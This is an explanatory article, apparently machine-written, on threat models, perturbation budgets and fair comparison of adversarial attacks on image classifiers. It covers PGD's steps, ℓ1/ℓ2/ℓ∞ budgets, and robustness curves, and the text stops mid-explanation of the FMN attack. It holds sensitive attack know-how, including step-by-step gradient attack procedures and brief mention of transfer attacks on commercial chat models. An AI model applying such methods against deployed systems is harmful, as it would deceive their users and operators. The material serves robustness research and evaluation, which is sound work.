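# Threat models and tuning protocols for comparing adversarial attacks on image classifiers

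## What an adversarial attack is and what a threat model specifies

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for a small change to a picture that makes the classifier return a wrong label. The changed picture is called an adversarial example, a term from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In that paper, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly tell, and AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, labelled several unrelated pictures "ostrich".

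Researchers have since published many attacks, usually with a comparison in which the new attack beats the old ones. The value of such a comparison depends on what each attack was allowed to do. A threat model specifies this by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.

### One image and one formula

The usual illustration of an adversarial attack comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The network GoogLeNet classified a photograph of a panda as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet classified the altered picture as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees no difference between the two.

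Write x for the original image, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. A changed image x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y,  ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,  and every entry of x′ lies between 0 and 1.

The first condition requires the classifier to make an error on x′. The second limits the size of the change to the perturbation budget ε. The third keeps x′ a valid image by restricting its pixel values to between 0 and 1, the range to which software commonly rescales a pixel's 256 brightness levels. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives essentially this definition but also requires the classifier to get the original x right. Papers differ on whether they include this requirement.

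Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such tiny changes matter. If the classifier has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn. No input changes by more than ε, but the effect grows with n, which is large for images. Even a 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 inputs. The researchers argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

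### Goal, knowledge and capability

The division of a threat model into three parts follows *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences written by researchers who had broken many of them.

The goal determines which errors count. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label the attacker chose beforehand. The untargeted goal is easier in principle, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. In practice, though, Carlini and colleagues point out that targeting each of the other labels in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run. Many untargeted attacks lower the confidence in the right label, while targeted attacks raise the confidence in another label, so the two searches can end at different images. An evaluator with an untargeted goal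 can therefore use targeted attacks too.

The attacker's knowledge is their access to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access, including the weights, and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel value changes. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have the weights. If the model returns a probability for each label, a score-based attack can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and recording how the probabilities change. If the model returns only the top label, a label-based attack has to search along the boundary between two labels. The Boundary Attack does this and often finds changes about as small as those found by the best white-box attacks, but it needs many more queries.

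A transfer attack may need no queries. The attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and submits them to the real one. This works because different networks share many errors. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial images of handwritten digits for one small network, and a second network with a different number of units misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in the second network.

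For defences, Carlini and colleagues adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the model. A fixed random vector added to every output does not meet the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not vice versa.

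For images, the attacker's capability is usually defined by a norm and a limit ε on the size of the change under that norm. The change x′ − x has one number for each colour channel of each pixel. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered entries (or, in some work, the altered pixels). The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, ℓ2 is their Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, set up a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by how well they withstand a standard set of attacks. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs, it fixes ε at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and at 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 labels, the ℓ∞ limit is 4/255.

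These budgets allow different changes to an image. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget can change one entry by half its full range, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit, if the other entries stay unchanged.

Researchers don't assume that real attackers keep to such limits. The norm is a proxy for the requirement that the picture still show the same thing, because turning a cat into a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. Carlini and colleagues call the ℓp threat model (ℓp is the general name for these norms) highly limited, but they defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this restricted problem as a "toy"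 problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

### Why a claim of robustness needs a threat model

A claim that a classifier is robust can be meaningfully tested only if the developer specifies which attacks count. If every attack counts, including flipping bits in the stored weights or painting the whole image grey, the claim is false of every classifier. If the developer can dismiss each successful attack as not the kind they had in mind, no experiment can contradict the claim. Carlini and colleagues conclude that without a threat model, a defence is either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable.

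A precise claim, such as "at least 60% of the test images keep their correct label under every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, even if the attacker has the weights", can be refuted by finding changes within the budget that leave more than 40% of the test images misclassified. Precise limits also make impossible claims easier to detect. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, and a paper that reports otherwise contains a mistake.

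Attackers, in turn, must stay within a defence's stated threat model if they want to refute its robustness claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5. Breaking it with ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 is useful evidence about its practical value but does not refute the claim, because an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image can reach an ℓ2 length of about 5.5, far above the claimed limit.

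### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks derive from the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda. The method computes the gradient of the loss, a number that rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. It then takes a single step, moving every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change.

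Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
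3. Move each pixel value by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project onto the ε-ball, the set of all images within ε of the original. In ℓ∞ this means that any value which has drifted more than ε from where it began goes back to the limit. In ℓ2 the attack shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.
5. Clip every value to the valid range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of iterations, and perhaps restart from other random points.

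In symbols, with Π for the projection and the clipping together,

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ).

For example, an attack with ε = 8 and α = 2 starts from the original image, where a pixel has the value 100 on the 0–255 scale. If the gradient points upward at every step, the value reaches 108 after four steps. The fifth step raises it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. Clipping stops a pixel that starts at 252 from going above 255, although the budget alone would allow 260.

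Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. In practice, PGD is less reliable than this suggests. Croce and Hein traced serious failures to its fixed step size and usual loss function, and built AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with preset settings, to remedy them.

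*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks, such as PGD, take ε as given and search for any change within that limit that causes an error. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error. The 2013 attack of Szegedy and colleagues was a minimum-norm attack that minimised the ℓ2 length of the change, subject to a chosen target label and valid pixel values.

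### What evaluators measure, and on which images

The natural measure for fixed-budget attacks is robust accuracy at ε, the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly both before the attack and under every allowed change. Images that it misclassifies before any attack therefore lower its robust accuracy. For minimum-distance attacks, the natural measure is the mean or median distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. A correctly classified image counts towards robust accuracy at ε exactly when this distance is greater than ε.

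The images come mainly from two collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It has no official validation set for choosing settings. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Its organisers have withheld the test labels for every year except 2010 to discourage tuning on them, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Most publications report accuracy on the validation images instead.

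ImageNet's validation set is usually used as the test set, so anyone who wants separate images for choosing settings has to find them elsewhere. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) sets aside 50,000 of the training images for this purpose. But the training images differ somewhat from the validation images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) notes that the training images came from several search engines, while the validation images came almost entirely from the photo site Flickr.

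Most of the classifiers in these tests come from adversarial training, in which an attack such as PGD alters the training images and the network learns to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues state this as a min–max problem, in which the goal is to find the weights that minimise the average, over images, of the highest loss that any allowed change can cause.

In an April 2026 snapshot of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, an ordinary network labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255. The top entry, an adversarially trained network, labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

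### Every attack gives an upper bound

The 73.71% is the share of images on which the attacks failed. The true robust accuracy could be lower, because no attack tries more than a minute fraction of the possible changes to an image. If the attacker may move each of 3,072 values by up to eight levels in either direction, the number of possible changes to one image has nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no efficient general method is known.

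A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that image, since anyone can run the altered image through the classifier and measure how much it was changed. A failure may mean that no adversarial example exists or that the search missed it. An attack can therefore overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it. The same is true of the minimum distance, because the smallest change an attack finds is at least as large as the smallest that exists.

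Several leaderboard entries lost robust accuracy under a later attack or one better suited to the model. One fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10%. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators transferred adversarial examples from the model it was based on. A third fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack, a black-box component of AutoAttack, with thirty random restarts instead of a single run.

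A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. One entry has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value lies between them. But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and for networks trained without the proof method, the provable figure is often far too low to be informative. Most models therefore have only the measured upper bound.

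An evaluator should therefore pool attacks image by image, counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 50 out of a hundred and another breaks images 41 to 90. An evaluator who used only one of them would estimate robust accuracy at 50%, but the two together break 90 images, so robust accuracy is at most 10%.

### Two questions with different rules

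An evaluator who wants to know how robust a model is may use any attack the threat model allows. More effort can only improve the estimate, whether it goes into more iterations, more restarts, several attacks at once, or an adaptive attack designed against that particular defence. Carlini and colleagues remark that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, so stopping early to save computation overstates the defence's robustness.

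If the evaluator instead wants to know which attack is better, the same freedom makes the comparison unreliable, because an attack can win through extra computation or an easier set of models. Cinà and colleagues list mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven computational budgets among the faults of published comparisons. Their benchmark, *AttackBench* (2024), uses the same models, data and computational budget for every attack. The thirty restarts of Square Attack were a sound way to learn more about one model, but they would be evidence that Square Attack is the better attack only if the other attacks had received the same extra computation.

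## Why attacks are compared at the same perturbation budget

A larger perturbation budget ε gives an attack more adversarial examples to find, whereas extra restarts give it more attempts at finding one within the same budget. Any changed image within ε₁ of the original is also within any larger ε₂, so the larger budget allows every adversarial example that the smaller one does, and usually many others. An attack at 16/255 has an easier task than an attack at 8/255, so a higher success rate at 16/255 is weak evidence that it is the better attack.

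The perturbation budget can greatly change an attack's success rate. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes FRA-Attack, a transfer attack on commercial chat models that accept images. Averaged over three such models, it succeeded on 4.0% of the test pairs at a budget of 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. A reader who saw the 28.3% and 60.0% results in separate papers, under different attack names, might conclude that one attack was twice as good as the other.

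Success rates measured at different budgets can rank two attacks only if the attack with the smaller budget has the higher rate. Suppose attack A breaks 50% of a set of images at 8/255, and attack B breaks 40% of the same images on the same model at 16/255. A is stronger, because all its adversarial examples would also count at 16/255. If the two rates were swapped, we couldn't tell which attack was stronger, since B's higher rate might be due to its larger budget. Carlini and colleagues also point out that an attack is probably faulty if its success rate falls as the budget ε grows, because adversarial examples found at a smaller ε remain valid at a larger one.

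Success rates measured at equal budgets are comparable only if they have the same denominator. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides the successes of an untargeted attack by the number of images the classifier got right before the attack, but divides those of a targeted attack by the number of all images. An early adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on CIFAR-10 before an attack and a robust accuracy of 45.8% during it, which gives an untargeted success rate of 47.5%.

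Minimum-norm attacks have no preset perturbation budget ε. To report a success rate for such an attack instead of a distance, an evaluator has to choose a threshold and count every larger perturbation as a failure. This threshold serves as ε and has to be the same for every attack.

### The customary budgets and where they came from

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list the usual reference values, for pixel values between 0 and 1:

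| Images | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

Transfer attacks often use an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, which is also FRA-Attack's default. *RobustBlack* (2024), a test of black-box attacks on ImageNet defences, reports results at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

The 8/255 budget goes back at least to 2017, when Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. They wrote that the set of allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity, but they did not derive either number from that criterion. In 2020, Croce and colleagues took the RobustBench thresholds from the literature, explaining that the true label should stay the same throughout the allowed set.

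The ℓ1 value has a similar history. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021), a paper on ℓ1 attacks, took ε = 12 from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019). Maini, Wong and Kolter had trained single networks to resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together.

The standard budget is less settled for ImageNet. Three of the ImageNet defences that Dong and colleagues tested in 2019 were designed for a budget of 16/255, four times the 4/255 that RobustBench later chose. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) use 8/255 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which language models try to break published defences, and call these values standard. An ImageNet result "at the standard budget" may therefore refer to either 4/255 or 8/255.

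*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports searching for a rigorous justification of the usual ℓ∞ budget and finding none, and states a suspicion that the choice is "purely empirical". *RoBIC* (2021), which proposes a measure without a budget, also calls the budgets of existing benchmarks arbitrary and notes that the RobustML benchmark does not keep its budget constant.

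### What a budget has to do

Researchers give three reasons for choosing a particular ε: perturbations of that size should not change an image's true label, new results should be comparable with old ones, and models and attacks should still differ in their results at that size. These reasons can lead to different values of ε.

ε must be small enough that the perturbation does not change an image's correct label. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read a digit under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. A budget of 0.2 is 51/255, more than six times the customary 8/255. Preserving the label rules out 51/255 but allows 4/255, 8/255 and probably 12/255, so this requirement alone does not explain the choice of 8/255.

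The upper limit on ε also depends on the images. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, keeps 8/255 for most of its datasets because previous work used it, but lowers ε to 3/255 for a set of greyscale tissue images to avoid changing their true labels. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that their network still had quite good accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, although changes of that size could confuse a person. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label is below 9, so a change of 4.5 is enough to move a typical digit at least halfway to a different one.

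Comparability with earlier results is a good reason to keep the perturbation budget the field already uses. A new attack tested at 7/255 would have no published results to compare with. Another reason is that a network adversarially trained at one ε may be much weaker just above it. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at ε = 0.3, resisted attacks well up to that budget but lost accuracy sharply soon after. An attack tested slightly above 0.3 would therefore look far stronger than one tested at 0.3, regardless of the quality of the two searches.

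The budget must also be one at which the attacks' success rates differ. Every attack fails if ε is too small and succeeds if it is too large. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network already has a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255, so strong white-box attacks tie on it, and evaluators need adversarially trained networks to tell them apart. For a transfer attack, a small budget can be the problem. FRA-Attack succeeds on only 4% of the pairs at 4/255, which leaves little room for differences between methods. Its inventors use 16/255 by default and describe 32/255 as far above what usually counts as imperceptible.

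A range of ε that is useful for one set of models may be useless for another, and the best ε for comparing attacks need not be the most realistic one. Scionis and colleagues also object that model rankings can change with ε. The customary value of 8/255 can still be used to compare attacks, provided that every attack gets it, but the results only show how the attacks compare at that value.

### Equal-looking budgets in different norms

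*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) sorts its attacks into five levels of strength. The "medium" level pairs the two customary CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and the other levels halve or double both numbers. Although they are paired, the two budgets allow very different changes to an image.

Let δ = x′ − x be the change and d the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. If every value moves by the full ℓ∞ budget ε, then

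‖δ‖₂ = ε√d = (8/255) × 55.4 ≈ 1.74,

‖δ‖₁ = εd = (8/255) × 3,072 ≈ 96.4.

Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a perturbation whose ℓ1 size is eight times the ℓ1 budget, a larger excess than in ℓ2. An attacker could change only 254 values by the full 8/255 within the ℓ2 budget, or 382 within the ℓ1 budget.

The next table gives the extremes for all three budgets. A level is one step on the 0–255 scale.

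| CIFAR-10 budget | Largest change to one value | Change to each value if spread evenly | Greatest ℓ2 length | Greatest ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| ℓ2 = 0.5 | 127.5 levels | 2.3 levels | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| ℓ1 = 12 | 255 levels | 1 level | 3.46 | 12 |

None of the sets of perturbations allowed by these ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets contains another. An attacker can turn a dozen black values fully bright only under the ℓ1 budget, and can shift the whole picture by eight levels only under the ℓ∞ budget. A 60% success rate for an ℓ1 attack and a 50% success rate for an ℓ∞ attack therefore measure performance on different problems, and no conversion factor makes them comparable.

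The ratios between the customary budgets also vary by dataset. At the common ImageNet input size of 224 × 224, an image has 150,528 values. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, twice the ℓ2 budget, and an ℓ1 norm of about 2,361, 59 times the ℓ1 budget. Relative to an ℓ∞ attack, an ℓ1 attack is therefore allowed a far smaller total change on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

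Training experiments also show that the norms pose different problems. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations. These networks withstood the combination better than networks trained on one kind, but their error rates were higher than the researchers could have hoped. Maini and his colleagues propose one legitimate way to combine norms, in which the attacker can use any of the three budgets and an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds. This gives each model a single score but doesn't rank an ℓ1 attack against an ℓ∞ attack.

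### Details that change the budget without changing its name

Two evaluators can both write "ε = 8/255" and allow different changes, for example because they scale pixel values differently. Some networks take inputs between −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. That range is twice as wide, so an ε of 8/255 lets each pixel value in the original image change by at most four levels instead of eight.

Standardisation has a larger effect. Many networks first subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the evaluator applies 4/255 after this step, the real change is 1/255, a quarter of the intended budget, which makes the attack look weak and the classifier look robust. If the three channels have different standard deviations, an ℓ2 limit applied after standardisation also permits larger changes in some colours than in others. *When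 Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial images, defines ε on the 0–1 scale and converts it for networks with standardised inputs. Making standardisation part of the classifier is less error-prone, because the attack then works only with raw pixel values.

Doubling an image's width and height quadruples its number of values, so the same change per value has twice the ℓ2 norm and four times the ℓ1 norm. A fixed ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget therefore becomes tighter, while an ℓ∞ budget can stay the same because it limits each value separately. For this reason, Croce and colleagues apply an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 to every ImageNet classifier whatever its input size, although they concede that differences in resolution and cropping make the attacks' search spaces not fully comparable. They also found that accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures varied by up to 0.16% between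 versions of the same software libraries, probably because of small differences in resizing, so they fixed the versions.

Clipping matters most in ℓ1. An attacker must satisfy both the norm limit and the valid range from 0 to 1, and earlier ℓ1 versions of projected gradient descent imposed these limits one after the other. For example, if an image has two values, 0.9 and 0.5, and the ℓ1 budget is 0.5, a gradient step might raise the values by 0.6 and 0.5. Projection onto the ℓ1 ball subtracts the same amount from both changes until they add up to 0.5, which leaves 0.3 and 0.2. But 0.9 can only rise by 0.1, so clipping cuts the first change to 0.1, and the attack uses only 0.3 of its budget. An exact projection onto both limits together gives changes of 0.1 and 0.4, which use the full 0.5.

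Croce and Hein proved that the two-step method never uses more of the budget than the exact projection and, under weak conditions, uses less. The exact method takes essentially the same time, and in almost all their tests it raised the loss and lowered the robust accuracy. The valid range also changes the best direction for a step. In the ℓ1 ball alone, the best single step puts the entire budget on one value. Since no value can move by more than 1, an attacker with a budget of 12 has to spread the step over an average of more than 24 values for a random image. Older attacks had the same nominal budget but could not use all of it, and Croce and Hein concluded that earlier work had overestimated ℓ1 robustness.

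Rounding can also reduce the budget. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) gives the CIFAR-10 budget as 0.031, whereas 8/255 is 0.03137. An attack on unrounded numbers loses about 1% of its budget. But an attack that has to produce an ordinary 8-bit image can change values only by whole levels, and eight levels exceed 0.031, so it can use only seven. Whole levels restrict ℓ1 attacks even more. With the ImageNet budget of 40, an attacker can change at most 10,200 of the 150,528 values by one level each, and changes spread more thinly than that disappear when the file is saved.

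An ℓ0 budget is ambiguous unless it specifies whether it counts pixels or individual colour values. A colour pixel has three values, so a budget of 24 pixels lets the attacker change up to 72 values, three times as many as a budget of 24 values.

Evaluators can catch most of these errors by measuring the distance between the final image and the original on the 0–1 scale, and counting a success only if that distance is within the budget. Checking the average distance isn't enough, because it can be below ε while individual images exceed it.

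### Attacks that spend equal budgets differently

Even a correctly enforced budget leaves the attacker free to decide how to distribute the change. In October 2026, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much this freedom matters. They kept the total ℓ1 budget B fixed and added a cap c on the change to any one value:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B,  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c,  and every entry of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

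With c = 1 the cap has no effect, and the problem is the usual ℓ1 one. The researchers then lowered c in steps from 64/255 to 2/255. They tested three attacks on six ordinary classifiers, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The attacks were APGD-ℓ1 (Croce and Hein), SLIDE (Tramèr and Boneh) and FMN-ℓ1, a minimum-norm attack. The main budgets were 4 for CIFAR and 20 for ImageNet, well below the customary 12 and 40. For each of the 18 combinations of attack and model, the researchers looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

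The selected cap was 32/255 or lower in all 18 cases. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median size of the largest single change fell by about 80%. The change also spread over nearly three times as many values, as measured by effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals k when k values change by equal amounts. For APGD-ℓ1 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 reduced the success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%.

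A capped attack might look more spread out only because it changes the image less in total. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues measured the ℓ1 size of each successful capped change and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that budget. For APGD-ℓ1 on ResNet-50, the median largest change to a single value was 0.457 (about 117 levels) without the cap and 0.016 (about 4 levels) with it. Both versions nearly always succeeded on these images, so a table of success rates at a fixed ℓ1 budget would show almost no difference between them.

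The attacks also differed in how large a single change they needed. On one CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the selected cap on a single change was 8/255 for APGD-ℓ1, 16/255 for FMN-ℓ1 and 32/255 for SLIDE. SLIDE's cap is harder to interpret because its capped version used a different projection from the original.

The results also depended on when the researchers imposed the cap. When they ran FMN-ℓ1 without a cap on a CIFAR-10 network and then clipped its result to 16/255, 3.8% of the attacks still succeeded. When the attack obeyed the cap from the start, 91.9% succeeded, because it could shift the part of the change that exceeded the cap to other pixel values. Clipping an attack's finished output to fit a comparison is therefore likely to make the attack look much weaker than it is.

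The uncapped success rates can understate what the ℓ1 budget allows. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, APGD-ℓ1 succeeded on 63.5% of the images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. The perturbations found with the cap also lie within the original ℓ1 budget, so the uncapped search must have missed many solutions available to it. APGD-ℓ1 came last in the uncapped comparison, behind SLIDE at 71.1% and FMN-ℓ1 at 76.0%, but with the cap it succeeded on more images than either of them had without one. The "97% retained" is likewise a share of what particular searches found, and the true share could be lower.

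Results varied more on adversarially trained classifiers. Against a network trained for ℓ1 robustness, APGD-ℓ1 kept 96.6% of its small success rate under a cap of 32/255. Against two networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, APGD-ℓ1 kept less than 95% of its success rate under every cap. SLIDE kept at least 97% of its success rate on these networks, under a cap of 64/255 for the CIFAR-10 network and 4/255 for the ImageNet one. The need for large single changes therefore depended on both the attack and the network.

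### How realistic norm budgets are

Shirian and colleagues also compared the pictures with LPIPS and DISTS, two learned measures of how different images look. For APGD-ℓ1 on ResNet-50, the cap of 4/255 reduced the median distance by 68% on LPIPS and 62% on DISTS. They did not test human viewers, but the result fits the old objection to norm budgets that perturbations of equal norm aren't always equally visible. Shifting a picture of fine black and white stripes sideways by one stripe changes every pixel value by its full range, yet the picture looks the same.

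Real attackers may not care about any of these norms either. Someone who wants a program to misread a road sign can attach stickers or choose the viewing angle, and has no reason to keep each pixel within eight levels of its original value. Croce and colleagues accept that physical attacks differ considerably from ℓp changes. They consider the ℓp model realistic where an attacker can submit an image file directly, and call robustness to small ℓp changes "necessary but not sufficient". Other researchers have proposed limits on rotations and shifts, on changes of colour, or on how much brightness an attack moves between pixels and how far.

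Defenders of norm budgets argue that these limits make claims testable. Two laboratories can check exactly whether a change is within 8/255, without asking a panel of viewers whether it is "small". Defenders also cite the argument by Carlini and colleagues that a classifier that fails within a narrow budget will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

This is a good argument for setting a precise budget, but it doesn't support any particular number, since it would apply equally to 6/255 or 10/255. Surviving every attack within the budget also doesn't show that a classifier is robust in general. A classifier that withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 may still fail when someone rotates the picture.

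Failure at a given budget is also weaker evidence of vulnerability to real attackers than it sounds, because they can often make larger changes but may lack the network's weights. At ε = 4/255, AutoAttack broke about 52% of the images that an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-18 had classified correctly. In *RobustBlack*, a black-box attack called BASES succeeded only 2.56% of the time against a robust ResNet-50 at the same ε, even with four times its usual computation. The networks and the scoring differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a network can fail against an attacker who has its weights and still be considerably resistant to one who does not.

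Finally, the reply concerns classifiers and carries over poorly to the ranking of attacks. A classifier that fails within a narrow budget also fails within every wider budget that contains the narrow one, but the ranking of two attacks can change between budgets. The attack that is better at finding ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 may be worse at finding stickers or rotations, and only a test under those limits can show whether it is.

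## Scoring attacks over all perturbation sizes

A test at a single perturbation budget ε records whether an attack broke each image within that limit, but not how small a change it needed. At ε = 8/255, an attack that needs a change of 2/255 scores the same as one that needs 7/255. An evaluator who knows the size of the change each attack needs for each image can compare the attacks at every ε.

The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε. Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest adversarial change that attack a found for image i, with dᵢ = 0 if the classifier already got the image wrong and dᵢ = ∞ if the attack found nothing. For n images, the curve is

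ρₐ(ε) = (number of images with dᵢ > ε) / n.

The curve of accuracy against ε starts at the accuracy on unaltered images and steps down as ε passes each image's distance dᵢ. A stronger attack gives a lower curve. The median distance is the ε at which the attack breaks half of the images. The area under the curve is the mean distance, because each of the n images adds 1/n to the curve's height from 0 up to dᵢ.

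### How much one point on the curve can hide

*Adversarial Robustness Curves*, a paper from 2019, proposed such curves in place of "point-wise" measures. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then looked at 22 robustness papers from three major conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one ε. They also compared small CIFAR-10 networks trained by four defence methods. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, their ℓ∞ results were:

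| ε | Adversarial training | Provable-defence training (KW) | Margin training plus adversarial training | Margin training for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two finite lists of budgets with no value in common, they can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second.

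Like Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, a network in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) was much less robust to perturbations larger than its training budget. Its robust accuracy fell from 72.98% at ε = 0.1, its training budget, to 8.35% at ε = 0.2.

The curves of two attacks on the same classifier can also cross. Suppose attack A breaks two images at distances 1 and 9, and attack B breaks them at 4 and 5. At ε = 2, A has broken one image and B none, but at ε = 6, B has broken both and A only one.

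### Tracing the curve

A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for every image, so the evaluator can compute the whole curve from a single run by counting how many distances exceed each ε. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which finds these distances by changing ε as it runs.

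FMN uses the margin L, which is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin is negative when the image is misclassified. Each iteration adjusts ε and then takes a gradient step that lowers L, projecting the result back to within ε of the original. The rule for ε depends on what the attack has found so far:

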